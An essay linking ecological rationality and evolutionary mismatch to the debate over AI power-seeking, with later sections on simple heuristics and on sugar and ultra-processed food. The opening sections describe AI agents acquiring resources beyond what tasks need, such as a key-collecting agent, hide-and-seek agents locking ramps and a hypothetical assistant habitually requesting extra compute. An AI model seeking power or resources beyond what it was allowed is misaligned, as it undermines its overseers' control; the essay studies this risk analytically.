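# Ecological rationality, evolutionary mismatch and the transfer of learned power-seeking heuristics

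## Learned shortcuts and the dispute over power-seeking AI

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a decision rule fits the structure of the environment in which an agent uses it. Psychologists developed the idea largely to explain how people can decide well with little information. Evolutionary mismatch is harm or lost fitness that arises because a trait evolved in one environment and now operates in another. Biologists developed this idea to explain why some inherited traits now do damage. Both ideas concern agents that act on rules from the past instead of working out the best action each time, and what happens when their surroundings change.

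The same question arises for AI systems, many of which learn their behavior through training. Training may leave some of them with habits of gathering resources, keeping options open or avoiding interruption. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether such habits would appear only in the settings where the systems learned them or also elsewhere, with results that nobody planned.

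### Why agents store solutions

A road accident illustrates most of the ideas in the dispute. On the evening of 13 December 1931, Winston Churchill, the British politician, was visiting New York and got out of a taxi near the middle of Fifth Avenue to cross the rest of the way on foot. Churchill (1932) wrote in a newspaper article that he "instinctively" looked left, saw headlights about 200 yards away, judged that he had time, and set off. A car coming from his right hit him. "Habit played me a deadly trick", he wrote. Traffic in England keeps to the left, so a pedestrian in the middle of an English road needs to watch for cars from the left, whereas in New York they come from the right.

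He could in principle have worked out where the danger was. Economists long described the ideal decision-maker as someone who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can find the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the agent, each multiplied by its probability. To calculate this, a pedestrian would have to estimate the speed and path of every car, the attention of every driver and his own walking pace for each moment at which he might step out, and the cars would have passed before he finished.

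Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s to replace this ideal with bounded rationality, the kind of rationality that real organisms can manage with the information and computation available to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* starts the case for it with the statistician I. J. Good's observation that the rules of rational choice take time and effort to apply, which a real agent has an interest in limiting. Simon pointed to chess, where fully calculating the best move would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and everyday problems are unlikely to be easier. His early suggestion was satisficing, which means going through the options until one meets a preset standard and then stopping. A pedestrian satisfices when he takes the first gap in the traffic that looks long enough.

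Satisficing still requires a new search each time. An agent can save more effort by storing the answer to a problem it has already solved. Cognitive scientists call this amortized inference. The agent does the thinking once and afterwards reuses an approximation of the result that takes little computation. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training AI models to give shorter answers, applies the idea to such models by analogy. It describes the effortful deliberation as taking place during training and a short correct answer from the trained model as the stored result, much as a chess expert sees a strong move without searching for it.

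In a simulation in *Habits of Mind* (2023), artificial agents solved silhouette puzzles by searching through possible moves, and some could also reuse action sequences they had used before. After training, the experimenters cut the search budget in stages from 50 nodes (a node is roughly one position the agent may examine) to one. On puzzles with recurring structure, the agents that reused old sequences lost less performance than those that only searched. On random puzzles, all the agents got worse to a similar degree. Stored solutions can therefore stand in for computation if the new problem resembles the old ones.

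Four terms describe what went wrong on Fifth Avenue. A *learned heuristic* is a rule mapping cues to actions that comes from learning or selection and that an agent follows without checking each time whether it serves the agent's ends. Churchill's rule was to look left when halfway across a busy road. The *native environment* of a heuristic is the range of situations in which learning or selection produced it, including the regularities that made it work. For Churchill's rule, this was English roads, with the regularity that cars in the far half approach from the left. The *trigger cue* is the feature of a situation that sets off the heuristic, here the experience of standing in the middle of a road with fast traffic in both directions. The *payoff* is the result for which learning or selection favored the heuristic, here reaching the other pavement unhurt. New York had the trigger cue but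 not the regularity. The two had always occurred together in England, so crossing English roads had never taught Churchill to tell them apart.

This is close to what psychologists mean by a habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) summarizes the usual account, in which repetition builds an association between a stimulus and a response, reward influences how fast the association forms, and eventually the stimulus triggers the action by itself. The person then responds to past rewards rather than present goals. After long training on a task, animals likewise keep performing it even when experimenters have changed what it earns. Some researchers whose work the paper reviews doubt that habits are ever independent of goals. Hommel, for instance, argues that people fall back on practiced actions because they have a general goal of acting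 quickly and easily. On either account, Churchill, who was late and impatient, did not check, although he had the facts he needed because his taxi had earlier driven up the right and center of the avenue.

### How reward and evolution select rules

AI systems can acquire heuristics in a similar way, through a process simple enough to write down. In training by reward, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, a system acts, its developers or an automatic scorer assign a number to the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated the same principle for animals as the law of effect, and *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* presents "model-free" learning as an influential modern version of it. A model-free learner keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings. In the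 version that *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes, the learner corrects its estimate after each attempt by a fraction of the difference between what it got and what it expected:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose every safe crossing earns a reward of 1, the estimate for looking left starts at 0, and *a* is 0.1. The estimate rises to 0.1 after one crossing, to 0.19 after two, and to about 0.995 after fifty. If the fifty-first crossing is in New York and earns 0, the estimate drops only to about 0.90, and the learner will look left again unless some other action has a higher estimate.

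A model-free learner stores one number per action, which takes little memory and is quick to use. But the number contains no information about why looking left worked, so the learner cannot use the news that Americans drive on the right. It has to go through enough bad crossings to lower the number. A planning system, which models how traffic moves and works out the consequences of each action, could change its behavior at once, but it needs far more computation.

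Large AI systems store what they have learned in the numerical weights of a neural network rather than in a list of estimates, and they are usually trained in more than one stage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) models a system that first learns to predict large amounts of data, such as text, and then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards that reflect human judgments of its behavior. The *training distribution* is the set of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets later. Churchill's habit underwent such a shift when he brought it from English roads, its training distribution, to Fifth Avenue. For simplicity, the paper assumes a clean break between training and deployment, the system's use in the world.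 A system that kept learning after its release would have some chance to unlearn a habit that no longer worked.

Evolution also selects rules by their results. Inherited variants that lead their bearers to leave more surviving offspring become more common, whatever the reason for their success, just as reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward. Neither process tests whether a rule would still work in surroundings that were absent from the ancestral past or from training.

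### Power as a means and power as a habit

Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, through resources, influence, continued operation or open options. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests treating it as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers, for almost any set of preferences.

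The best-known reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which does not depend on habit. In the leading statement of the thesis, published in 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) and in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely, he argued, to pursue those means. They include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Churchill, for example, had to survive to carry out any of his plans that week, from visiting his friend to lecturing in Brooklyn the next night, and he would have had to survive to carry out quite different plans too.

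In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes Bostrom's inference from the claim that power would be useful for many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. The second claim is harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The degree of power sought also matters, because an agent that wants a monthly salary wants far less power than one that wants control of the world.

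The inference also depends on the agent recognizing what power is useful for. Carlsmith builds this into his argument, which concerns systems that plan using a model of the world and understand what they would gain from power over people. But Churchill looked left out of habit, without reasoning that survival would serve his plans. A system could come to gather resources in the same way.

Suppose developers train an AI assistant on thousands of office tasks, many of which benefit from extra computing time. Early in training, the assistant requests more time on some attempts and not on others, more or less at random. The attempts with extra time succeed more often and earn more reward, so the training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to request time in similar situations. After enough rounds, the mere availability of computing time triggers the request. If the assistant later meets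 a task that needs almost no computation, it may still request more time because time is available. The assistant never has to represent power as a goal or reason about what power would bring it. A heuristic like this, which has the effect of gaining or keeping power whether or not the agent is aiming for power, is a *power-seeking heuristic*.

Ngo and his co-authors describe a closely related possibility. They point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them. They compare this to humans evolving a desire for social approval because approval went along with reproductive success. Their argument assumes that the system represents the goal internally, which is a stronger assumption than a bare rule from cue to action. They cite a small-scale example of learned behavior outlasting its usefulness, an experiment in which Langosco and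 colleagues rewarded an artificial agent for opening boxes in a simple game where each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently kept collecting keys, most of which had no box to open. The experiment shows that a trained agent can keep gathering resources in a setting where this is no longer useful. However, the agent and its environment were very simple, and Thorstad doubts that systems with much broader training would make such errors nearly as often.

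It is often hard to tell from behavior alone whether a system gathers resources by habit or by plan. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of them. The hiders, for example, locked a ramp inside their own room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful, but adds that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents. The hiders may have predicted what the seekers would do with the ramp, or training may simply have reinforced locking it because the hiders tended to do better in games where they did so.

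### Two conclusions and their bearing on forecasts

People who accept that AI systems could learn power-seeking heuristics draw opposite conclusions from this. One view is that learned power-seeking will stay narrow, because heuristics work only where the regularities they rely on hold. A system that has learned to gather resources in its training environment will therefore not gain much power from the same habits elsewhere.

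According to the rival view, the habits will misfire. A new setting will contain the old trigger cue, and the system will start acquiring things or holding on to them, but this will produce neither the original payoff nor anything its developers intended. Nobody can predict where this will happen, because nobody knows exactly which cues training has tied to the behavior.

The answer affects how to forecast the behavior of AI systems. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. One premise of his calculation is that some deployed systems will receive inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended and damaging ways. He briefly notes that a system might value power for its own sake because power was associated with good performance in training, but he focuses on systems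 that plan and find power useful. His estimate therefore leaves open how much risk to add for systems that acquire power out of habit.

Predicting what a planning system will do requires knowing its goals and how well it understands its situation, whereas predicting a habit requires comparing the situations that occurred in training, and the cues they shared, with those the system will meet in use. If learned power-seeking stays narrow, testing a system in settings close to its training will cover most of the danger from this source. If it misfires, good behavior in those settings is weak evidence of how the system will behave elsewhere, just as decades of safe crossings in London were a poor basis for predicting what Churchill would do on Fifth Avenue.

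## When simple rules succeed and when they fail

Churchill's habit of looking left worked in London because it fitted the traffic there. To predict how a learned heuristic will do in a new environment, we therefore need to know which features of the old one make it work. Psychologists have studied this in most detail for rules of judgment, such as rules for guessing which of two cities has more people, because they can specify both the rule and the environment exactly and count the errors.

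Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that nobody can explain an organism's choices by studying its mind alone. He compared mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. According to *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000), later researchers took up Simon's point about the limits of the mind but mostly neglected his point about the environment. Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer belonged to the ABC Research Group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, which built on Simon's argument and used the term ecological rationality to draw attention back to the environment. The term describes a fit between a rule and its surroundings, so the same rule can be rational in one environment and irrational in another.

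Organ donation shows how much the environment affects what a simple rule produces. Todd and Gigerenzer report in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that 28 percent of Americans but 99.9 percent of French people were potential donors. Most people in both countries seem to follow the same rule: stick with the default if there is one. In most American states people had to sign up to become donors, while in France they were donors unless they opted out.

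### Deciding on one good reason

The group's best-known heuristic is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two objects scores higher on some measure. The person using it has a set of cues, which in the simplest version are facts that are either true of an object (1) or not (0). For the size of German cities, one cue is whether the city has hosted an exposition and another is whether it has a soccer team in the top league. The rule has three steps:

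1. Go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is *C*/(*C* + *W*), where *C* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong guesses it gives in pairs where it is true of only one object.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Choose the object for which that cue is true.

The exposition cue has a validity of 0.91 and the soccer cue 0.87, so a person who knows that only one of two cities has hosted an exposition picks that city without considering the soccer cue.

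Whether it is wise to stop at the first cue that distinguishes two objects depends on how much the unexamined cues matter. Suppose there are four cues, and an object's true score is the sum of the weights of the cues that are true of it. Object A has the profile 1000 (only the first cue is true) and object B has 0111. Take-the-best picks A after checking only the first cue. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the choice is right. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same steps still lead to A, but A scores 4 and B scores 6, so the choice is wrong.

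Psychologists call the first set of weights *noncompensatory*, meaning that each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. Since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, no combination of later cues can make up for losing on an earlier one. With such weights, take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up every weight. The second set is not noncompensatory, because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1.

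Take-the-best can still do well when the weights lack this property. Four cues allow 16 profiles and so 120 different pairs. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, take-the-best is wrong in only three of these pairs, and five more are ties. In many of the others, one object is at least as good as its rival on every cue, or has at least as many true cues at every point down the list. In both cases the object that take-the-best chooses cannot have the lower total, provided the weights do not increase down the list. How badly take-the-best does in the second environment therefore depends on which pairs appear there, and a person who used it and met only the pair 1000 and 0111 would always be wrong.

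Şimşek (2013) checked how often these favorable conditions hold by comparing every pair of objects in each of 51 data sets from fields including medicine, ecology and business. In half of the data sets, at least 90 percent of the pairs met one of the conditions under which a rule like take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum. This result makes it unlikely that the German cities were a lucky choice, although data sets from textbooks and online repositories are not a random sample of the problems people face.

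### Why ignoring information can help

Noncompensatory weights explain how take-the-best can match a method that uses every cue. To explain how it can do better, researchers use an account of prediction error from statistics. Someone who has to learn from a limited sample makes errors that come from three sources:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction a method would give over many samples. Variance measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. A darts player whose throws all land close together, slightly left of the bull's-eye, has some bias and little variance. A player whose throws scatter evenly around the bull's-eye has no bias but may still miss by more on a typical throw.

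A method that estimates many quantities from the data can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also overfits, meaning that it fits the accidents of the particular sample. A rule with little or nothing to estimate cannot overfit much. For example, some experienced managers decide which customers are still active by asking whether they have bought anything in the last nine months. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) found that this rule predicted future purchases more accurately than a standard statistical model that used more information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use such results to argue that less information and computation can increase accuracy, whereas the usual view had been that people sacrifice accuracy to save effort.

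The ABC Research Group tested the idea on 20 data sets, averaging 7.7 cues each. It compared take-the-best with three other methods: multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue; Dawes's rule, which counts the cues for and against each object; and Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but uses the cues in random order. The researchers scored each method first on the data used to train it, and then on parts of the data sets held out from training. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

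| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on known data but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost only four, as the bias-variance account predicts. The winning margin of two or three points is small, though, and Todd and Gigerenzer report that the heuristics came close to more sophisticated Bayesian methods without matching them. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, also challenged the explanation. They built a range of models with simple heuristics at one end and ordinary regression at the other. In all their simulations, the best model lay in between, using all the information but giving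 it less weight. This suggests that it helps to be cautious about what a small sample appears to show, and that ignoring cues is an easy but rather crude way to do that.

A similar argument has taken place in finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that calculates the best division of an investor's money from the average returns of the available assets and the way those returns move together. The 1/*N* rule uses no data and splits the money equally over *N* assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared it with 14 models, including Markowitz's method and extensions of it, on seven sets of real returns. They estimated each model from past months and tested it on later ones, and no model was consistently better than 1/*N*. They calculated that the optimizing methods would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform equal division for 25 assets resembling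 American shares. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied that the optimizing methods had failed to beat 1/*N* because their expected returns came from short recent periods. When they used longer histories, optimized portfolios usually did better than equal division. Both findings fit the bias-variance account, since longer histories reduce variance, but the reply means that the success of 1/*N* depends on how much usable data the investor has.

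These comparisons show that a simple rule copes well with sampling accidents, but they don't test whether it transfers to a changed environment. The "new data" in the 20 data sets were further cases from the same environments, with the same relations between cues and answers. Todd and Gigerenzer claim that simple rules can also survive some environmental change, because the most important cues tend to remain important. They write that April will probably bring showers to northern places year after year, while the flowers of May depend on many smaller factors that vary. This is plausible for moderate changes. But the side of the road on which cars approach is about as important as a cue for pedestrians can be, and it was what differed between London and New York.

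### When recognition points the wrong way

The recognition heuristic lets us calculate how much such a reversal reduces accuracy. The rule is that a person who recognizes only one of two objects should guess that it scores higher. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Every German had heard of San Diego, and about half had never heard of San Antonio. The Americans could not use the rule because they knew both names.

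Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out how well a person will do on a test that covers all pairs from a set of *N* objects of which the person recognizes *n*:

*f*(*n*) = [2*n*(*N* − *n*)α + ½(*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)β] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

The first term covers pairs in which the person recognizes exactly one object, and α, the recognition validity, is the share of such pairs in which the recognized object scores higher. The second covers pairs in which the person recognizes neither object and can only guess, so is right half the time. The third covers pairs in which the person recognizes both objects and has to rely on other knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability β, the knowledge validity. The formula counts every pair twice, once in each order, and dividing by *N*(*N* − 1) turns these counts into shares of the test.

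Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a French schoolgirl who is asked which of two German cities is larger, with pairs drawn from the 100 largest. She has heard of 50 of them, so she recognizes exactly one city in about 50.5 percent of the pairs, neither in about 24.7 percent and both in about 24.7 percent. If she is right 80 percent of the time when she picks the only city she recognizes (α = 0.8), 50 percent when she recognizes neither and guesses, and 60 percent when she recognizes both (β = 0.6), her expected score is 0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.5 + 0.247 × 0.6, or about 0.68. Her elder sister has heard of all 100 cities, so she can never use the recognition rule and scores 0.60.

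Now suppose the next test asks which of two cities has lower rents, and that the familiar city is the right answer in only 40 percent of the mixed pairs. With β still at 0.6, the girl's expected score falls to about 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin for every question, even though her memory, her rule and the city names are the same. Her recognition still contains useful information, because if she reversed the rule and always picked the unfamiliar city, she would be right in 60 percent of the mixed pairs and score about 0.58 overall.

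The calculation assumes that α and β stay fixed however many objects a person recognizes. Smithson (2010) disputes this in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had anticipated part of this objection with a simulation that let α and β vary as a program learned the names of 83 German cities in order of fame. The program still made fewer correct guesses when it knew all 83 cities and two useful facts about each than when it knew only 23 cities.

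They also made the rule reduce accuracy in the laboratory. Sixteen residents of Munich took repeated tests on American cities over several weeks, so they saw the same unfamiliar names again and again. When a question paired a city they had known before the study with one they had not, they judged the unknown city to be larger 9.6 percent of the time in the first week and 17.2 percent by the fourth. On questions repeated from the first test, their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.3 percent. The drop and the group were both small, but the mechanism is clear. Outside the laboratory, a name feels familiar partly because the city is big enough to be in the news. The experimenters produced that familiarity, which is the rule's trigger cue, through repetition that had nothing to do with size.

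### Choosing the rule

An agent with several heuristics also needs a way to pick the right one. Suppose option A has the cues 1000 and option B has 0111. Take-the-best chooses A, while tallying, which counts the true cues, chooses B. A is right if the cue weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, but B is right if they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a person who has both rules still needs to know which environment they are in. If another rule makes that choice, it must also fit the environment.

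People sometimes choose the rule that suits their environment. Todd and Gigerenzer cite an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants tended to use whichever was more accurate in the environment, take-the-best or a weighted sum. They add that few people rely on name recognition to judge the size of a place like Chernobyl, which they know is famous for other reasons. They write that how people detect which kind of environment they are in "remains an open question".

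In other cases people follow the rule even when they have information that points the other way. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that German cities with a top-league soccer team are usually larger than those without, and then asked them which was larger, a city they knew to have no team or one they had never heard of. The soccer information favored the unknown city, yet the students picked the familiar one in 273 of 296 such choices. The experimenters had designed the pairs so that familiarity predicted size no better than chance, but the students could not have known this. Wild rats follow a similar rule, preferring food they have smelled on another rat's breath even if that rat is visibly ill.

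When critics raised the problem of selection, Todd and Gigerenzer replied that "heuristic selection may not always be a problem" (quoted in Stearns and Dreher, 2016, *Todd and Gigerenzer precis of simple heuristics that make us smart*). The task does rule out many heuristics. The recognition heuristic, for instance, applies only if the person recognizes some objects and not others. But this does not help a person choose between take-the-best and tallying, which apply to the same tasks and use the same cues.

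A deeper difficulty is explaining where a well-matched set of rules could come from. The ABC Research Group proposes that evolution and learning have fitted an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics to the environment. Each heuristic is easy to run, so many researchers assumed that the theory avoids the impossible calculations of ideal rationality. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) questioned this assumption with a proof, which *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) extended.

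Rich and colleagues model an environment as a list of situations, each specifying which events are present and which actions would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a checklist of the form "if this event is present, take this action; otherwise check the next". A toolbox consists of several such checklists and a selector, itself a checklist, that decides which of them to use. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action. The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size whose ecological rationality in a given environment reaches a chosen minimum.

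With only 10 events and 10 actions there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes, and with 40 events there are more toolboxes than elementary particles in the universe. Size alone doesn't make a search hard, since clever methods can search some huge spaces quickly, so the researchers also proved that the problem is *NP-hard*. If a conjecture that almost all computer scientists accept is true, this means no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The best methods guaranteed to work would then probably be little better than trying everything. If the number of steps doubled with each added event, a search with 60 events would take about a billion billion steps.

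The result also holds for several easier versions of the problem. It holds for any required share of satisfactory actions above zero. It holds if there are only two actions, and even if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. It also holds if each heuristic always produces the same action, so that the action depends only on which heuristic the selector picks. Running a selector takes little computation in this model, but finding a good one is intractable.

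In the version of the problem most relevant to changing environments, the agent already has a good toolbox and the environment changes by a single event, situation or action. Finding a good toolbox for the new environment is still NP-hard. A small change in the environment may require reorganizing the whole toolbox, and a process that improves the toolbox one small step at a time can get stuck far from any acceptable solution.

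Toolbox theorists cannot easily dismiss this kind of argument, because they have used it themselves to reject models of the mind as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Rich and colleagues consider several replies, including that people obviously use heuristics successfully, so evolution must have solved the problem somehow. They answer that researchers picked the successful examples by hand, choosing both the task and the environment, and that showing a good match exists does not explain how an adaptive process could find it. They also reject luck as an explanation, because the environment keeps changing and our ancestors would have had to be lucky repeatedly.

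A stronger reply is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which real environments may never contain. Rich and colleagues accept that this could be true, but think toolbox theorists would have to identify the features of real environments that make adaptation feasible. This seems right, and it limits what the proof establishes. People may well have good toolboxes, but we cannot infer from selection or learning alone that an agent's rules will fit its world, or that they will be easy to repair after a change. In another paper, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that two rival theories also move the intractable problem from the organism to the evolution that produced it. One theory holds that minds make the best use of limited computing resources, and the other that minds consist of many specialized mechanisms.

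### Measuring the fit in advance

The question is easier to answer for a single rule, because researchers can often measure the structure that rule needs. For recognition, Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how often the *Chicago Tribune* had mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. The number of mentions correlated at 0.70 with a city's population and at 0.79 with recognition, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Population and recognition correlated at 0.60. They found similar correlations for American cities, using mentions in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and recognition by students in Salzburg.

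The rule will work wherever both links hold, even in settings very different from the one in which a person learned it. People did not evolve to predict tennis matches, but in 2003 the pooled name recognition of tennis novices correctly predicted 72 percent of the men's matches at Wimbledon, against 69 percent for the experts' ratings. Successful players get into the newspapers, as large cities do. The rule can also fail in a familiar setting if one of the links is missing. Essen and Dortmund are large German cities that appeared in the *Tribune* less often than their size would suggest, and fewer Chicagoans recognized them as a result. A Chicagoan who relied on recognition would tend to underestimate their size, although recognition worked well for most other German cities.

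## Evolutionary mismatch and the case of sugar

A Chicagoan who underestimates Dortmund's population can look it up and do better next time, but inherited tastes are harder to correct. Natural selection fitted them to the lives of our distant ancestors, and children today start out with much the same tastes in very different surroundings. The liking for sugar is a standard example of the trouble this can cause, although some parts of the usual story have much better evidence than others.

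### The parts of a mismatch

The philosophers Elisabeth Lloyd and Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a way to check such stories in a white paper, now available as ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024). They divide every claim of mismatch into three parts: the ancestral environment in which a trait evolved (E1), the new environment (E2) and the trait itself (T). T is mismatched if it does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1. The harm may be to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, or to welfare, as with a painful disease that starts after people have had children.

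Birds on remote islands without mammalian predators, for example, often evolve to be fearless. When such predators arrive, fearlessness (T) becomes disastrous. It may have been useful in E1, because a bird that never flees has more time for other things. Or it may have been neutral, the result of mutations that selection did not remove. Lloyd, Sober and Wilson count both cases as mismatch, whereas older terms such as "adaptive lag" cover only traits that used to be useful.

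E1 is the native environment of an inherited trait, meaning whatever conditions mattered to the selection of that trait, so it can differ in place and period from one trait to another. For the human eye, it is life outdoors, with things to look at both near and far. For appetite, it may go back much further, since some of the genes involved are so old that nematode worms have them too.

### Harm or failure

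Under a rival definition in the philosophy of biology, a mismatch is any environmental change that stops a trait from performing its proper function or makes it worse at doing so, whether or not the organism is harmed. A trait's proper function, as the philosopher Karen Neander uses the term, is the effect for which selection favored the trait. For example, mice that live where there are no cats cannot use their ways of escaping from cats. This is a mismatch under the rival definition but not under the one given by Lloyd and her co-authors, because the absence of cats does the mice no harm.

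The two definitions also give different results for soft drinks. Suppose selection favored a liking for sweetness because it led people to food that contained energy. Diet cola triggers this liking but supplies almost no energy. The trait fails to perform its function, so this is a mismatch by the function-based definition even if the drink is harmless. Ordinary cola does supply energy. If it also makes people ill, it is a mismatch by the harm-based definition but not by the function-based one, because the trait has still led people to energy. One could avoid this result by saying that the trait's function was to keep the body healthy rather than to find energy. It is hard to say which description is right, because finding energy and staying healthy usually went together in E1.

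Diet cola is a misfire because the cue triggers the behavior but the payoff does not follow. Ordinary cola does deliver the immediate payoff, but people may still be worse off. The function-based definition is better for asking whether an old rule still works. It also lets us ask whether a new environment is good for us, a question that makes no sense if every mismatch is harmful by definition. The harm-based definition is better for asking how sugar affects health.

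### From honey to refined sugar

The usual explanation is that people evolved to like sweetness because it was a sign of useful food. On this account, when sugar became cheap and plentiful, people ate more than they needed and many became ill.

The evidence is strongest for the claims about taste. In the wild, sweetness comes mostly from ripe fruit, honey and mother's milk, which are all good sources of energy, and babies like it from birth. The gut also affects what we like. When sugar reaches it, nerves carry a signal to the brain that strengthens the liking for whatever flavor came with the sugar. Mice without a working sense of sweetness still come to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because of this signal. The body can therefore check whether something sweet contained energy. This helps against sweet things with little or no energy, but much less against food with too much,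 because the tongue and the gut both respond favorably to it.

Our ancestors probably ate very sweet food more often than people often claim. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, name honey as their favorite food, and researchers have estimated that it supplies around 15 percent of their calories. Honey is about 80 percent sugar, compared with about 10 percent for cola. The Hadza today are not a perfect guide to the distant past, but foragers who could find bees' nests had access to food sweeter than most of what supermarkets sell.

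The effort needed to get sugar has changed more. A Hadza man who wants honey has to find a nest, often climb a large tree, and deal with the bees, and he does better in some seasons than in others. In England, sugar was a luxury for the rich in the mid-seventeenth century. By 1900, according to the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, it supplied nearly a fifth of the calories in the English diet. A rule such as "eat sweet food whenever you can get it" does little damage if getting it takes half a day. Sweetness is still a fairly good sign of energy, but the rule also relied on sugar being scarce.

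### Do modern foods make people eat too much?

It is harder to show that cheap, sweet food leads people to eat more than they need. The best experiments test ultra-processed food, not sugar alone. The most common definition of ultra-processed food covers branded products that companies make by combining additives with cheap ingredients extracted from whole foods. Many of these products are sweet, but many breads and ready meals also qualify.

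In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues published a trial in which 20 adults lived on a research ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on a diet that got about 81 percent of its energy from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet without any, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* notes that the researchers matched the diets on offer for calories, sugar, salt and fiber. Participants still ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*. They also gained about 0.9 kilograms on it.

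If both diets offered the same amount of sugar, the amount available cannot explain why people overate on one of them. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, object that the diets differed in added sugar. The diets can differ in added sugar and still match in total sugar, because fruit contains sugar naturally. Sugar in a drink may well affect people differently from sugar in an apple, but then the important difference is the form of the food, not just its sweetness.

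Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a re-analysis of Hall's data, found that people on the unprocessed diet favored fruit and vegetables and ate meals that were 57 percent heavier but contained less energy, about 719 kilocalories against 830. One possible explanation is that people partly judge how much they have eaten by its bulk, which works well as long as most food is bulky. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that led them to eat quickly and one with textures that slowed them down. Eating speed had a lasting effect on energy intake.

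Rutigliani and colleagues doubt that Hall's result would have lasted. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kilocalories a day, while intake on the other diet stayed about level. If the gap between the diets averaged 508 kilocalories and shrank at that rate, it was about 340 kilocalories on the last day and would have disappeared around 13 days later. This assumes the decline would have stayed linear, which two weeks of data cannot establish. The gap could instead have settled at a lower level, and even 100 extra kilocalories a day would matter over several years.

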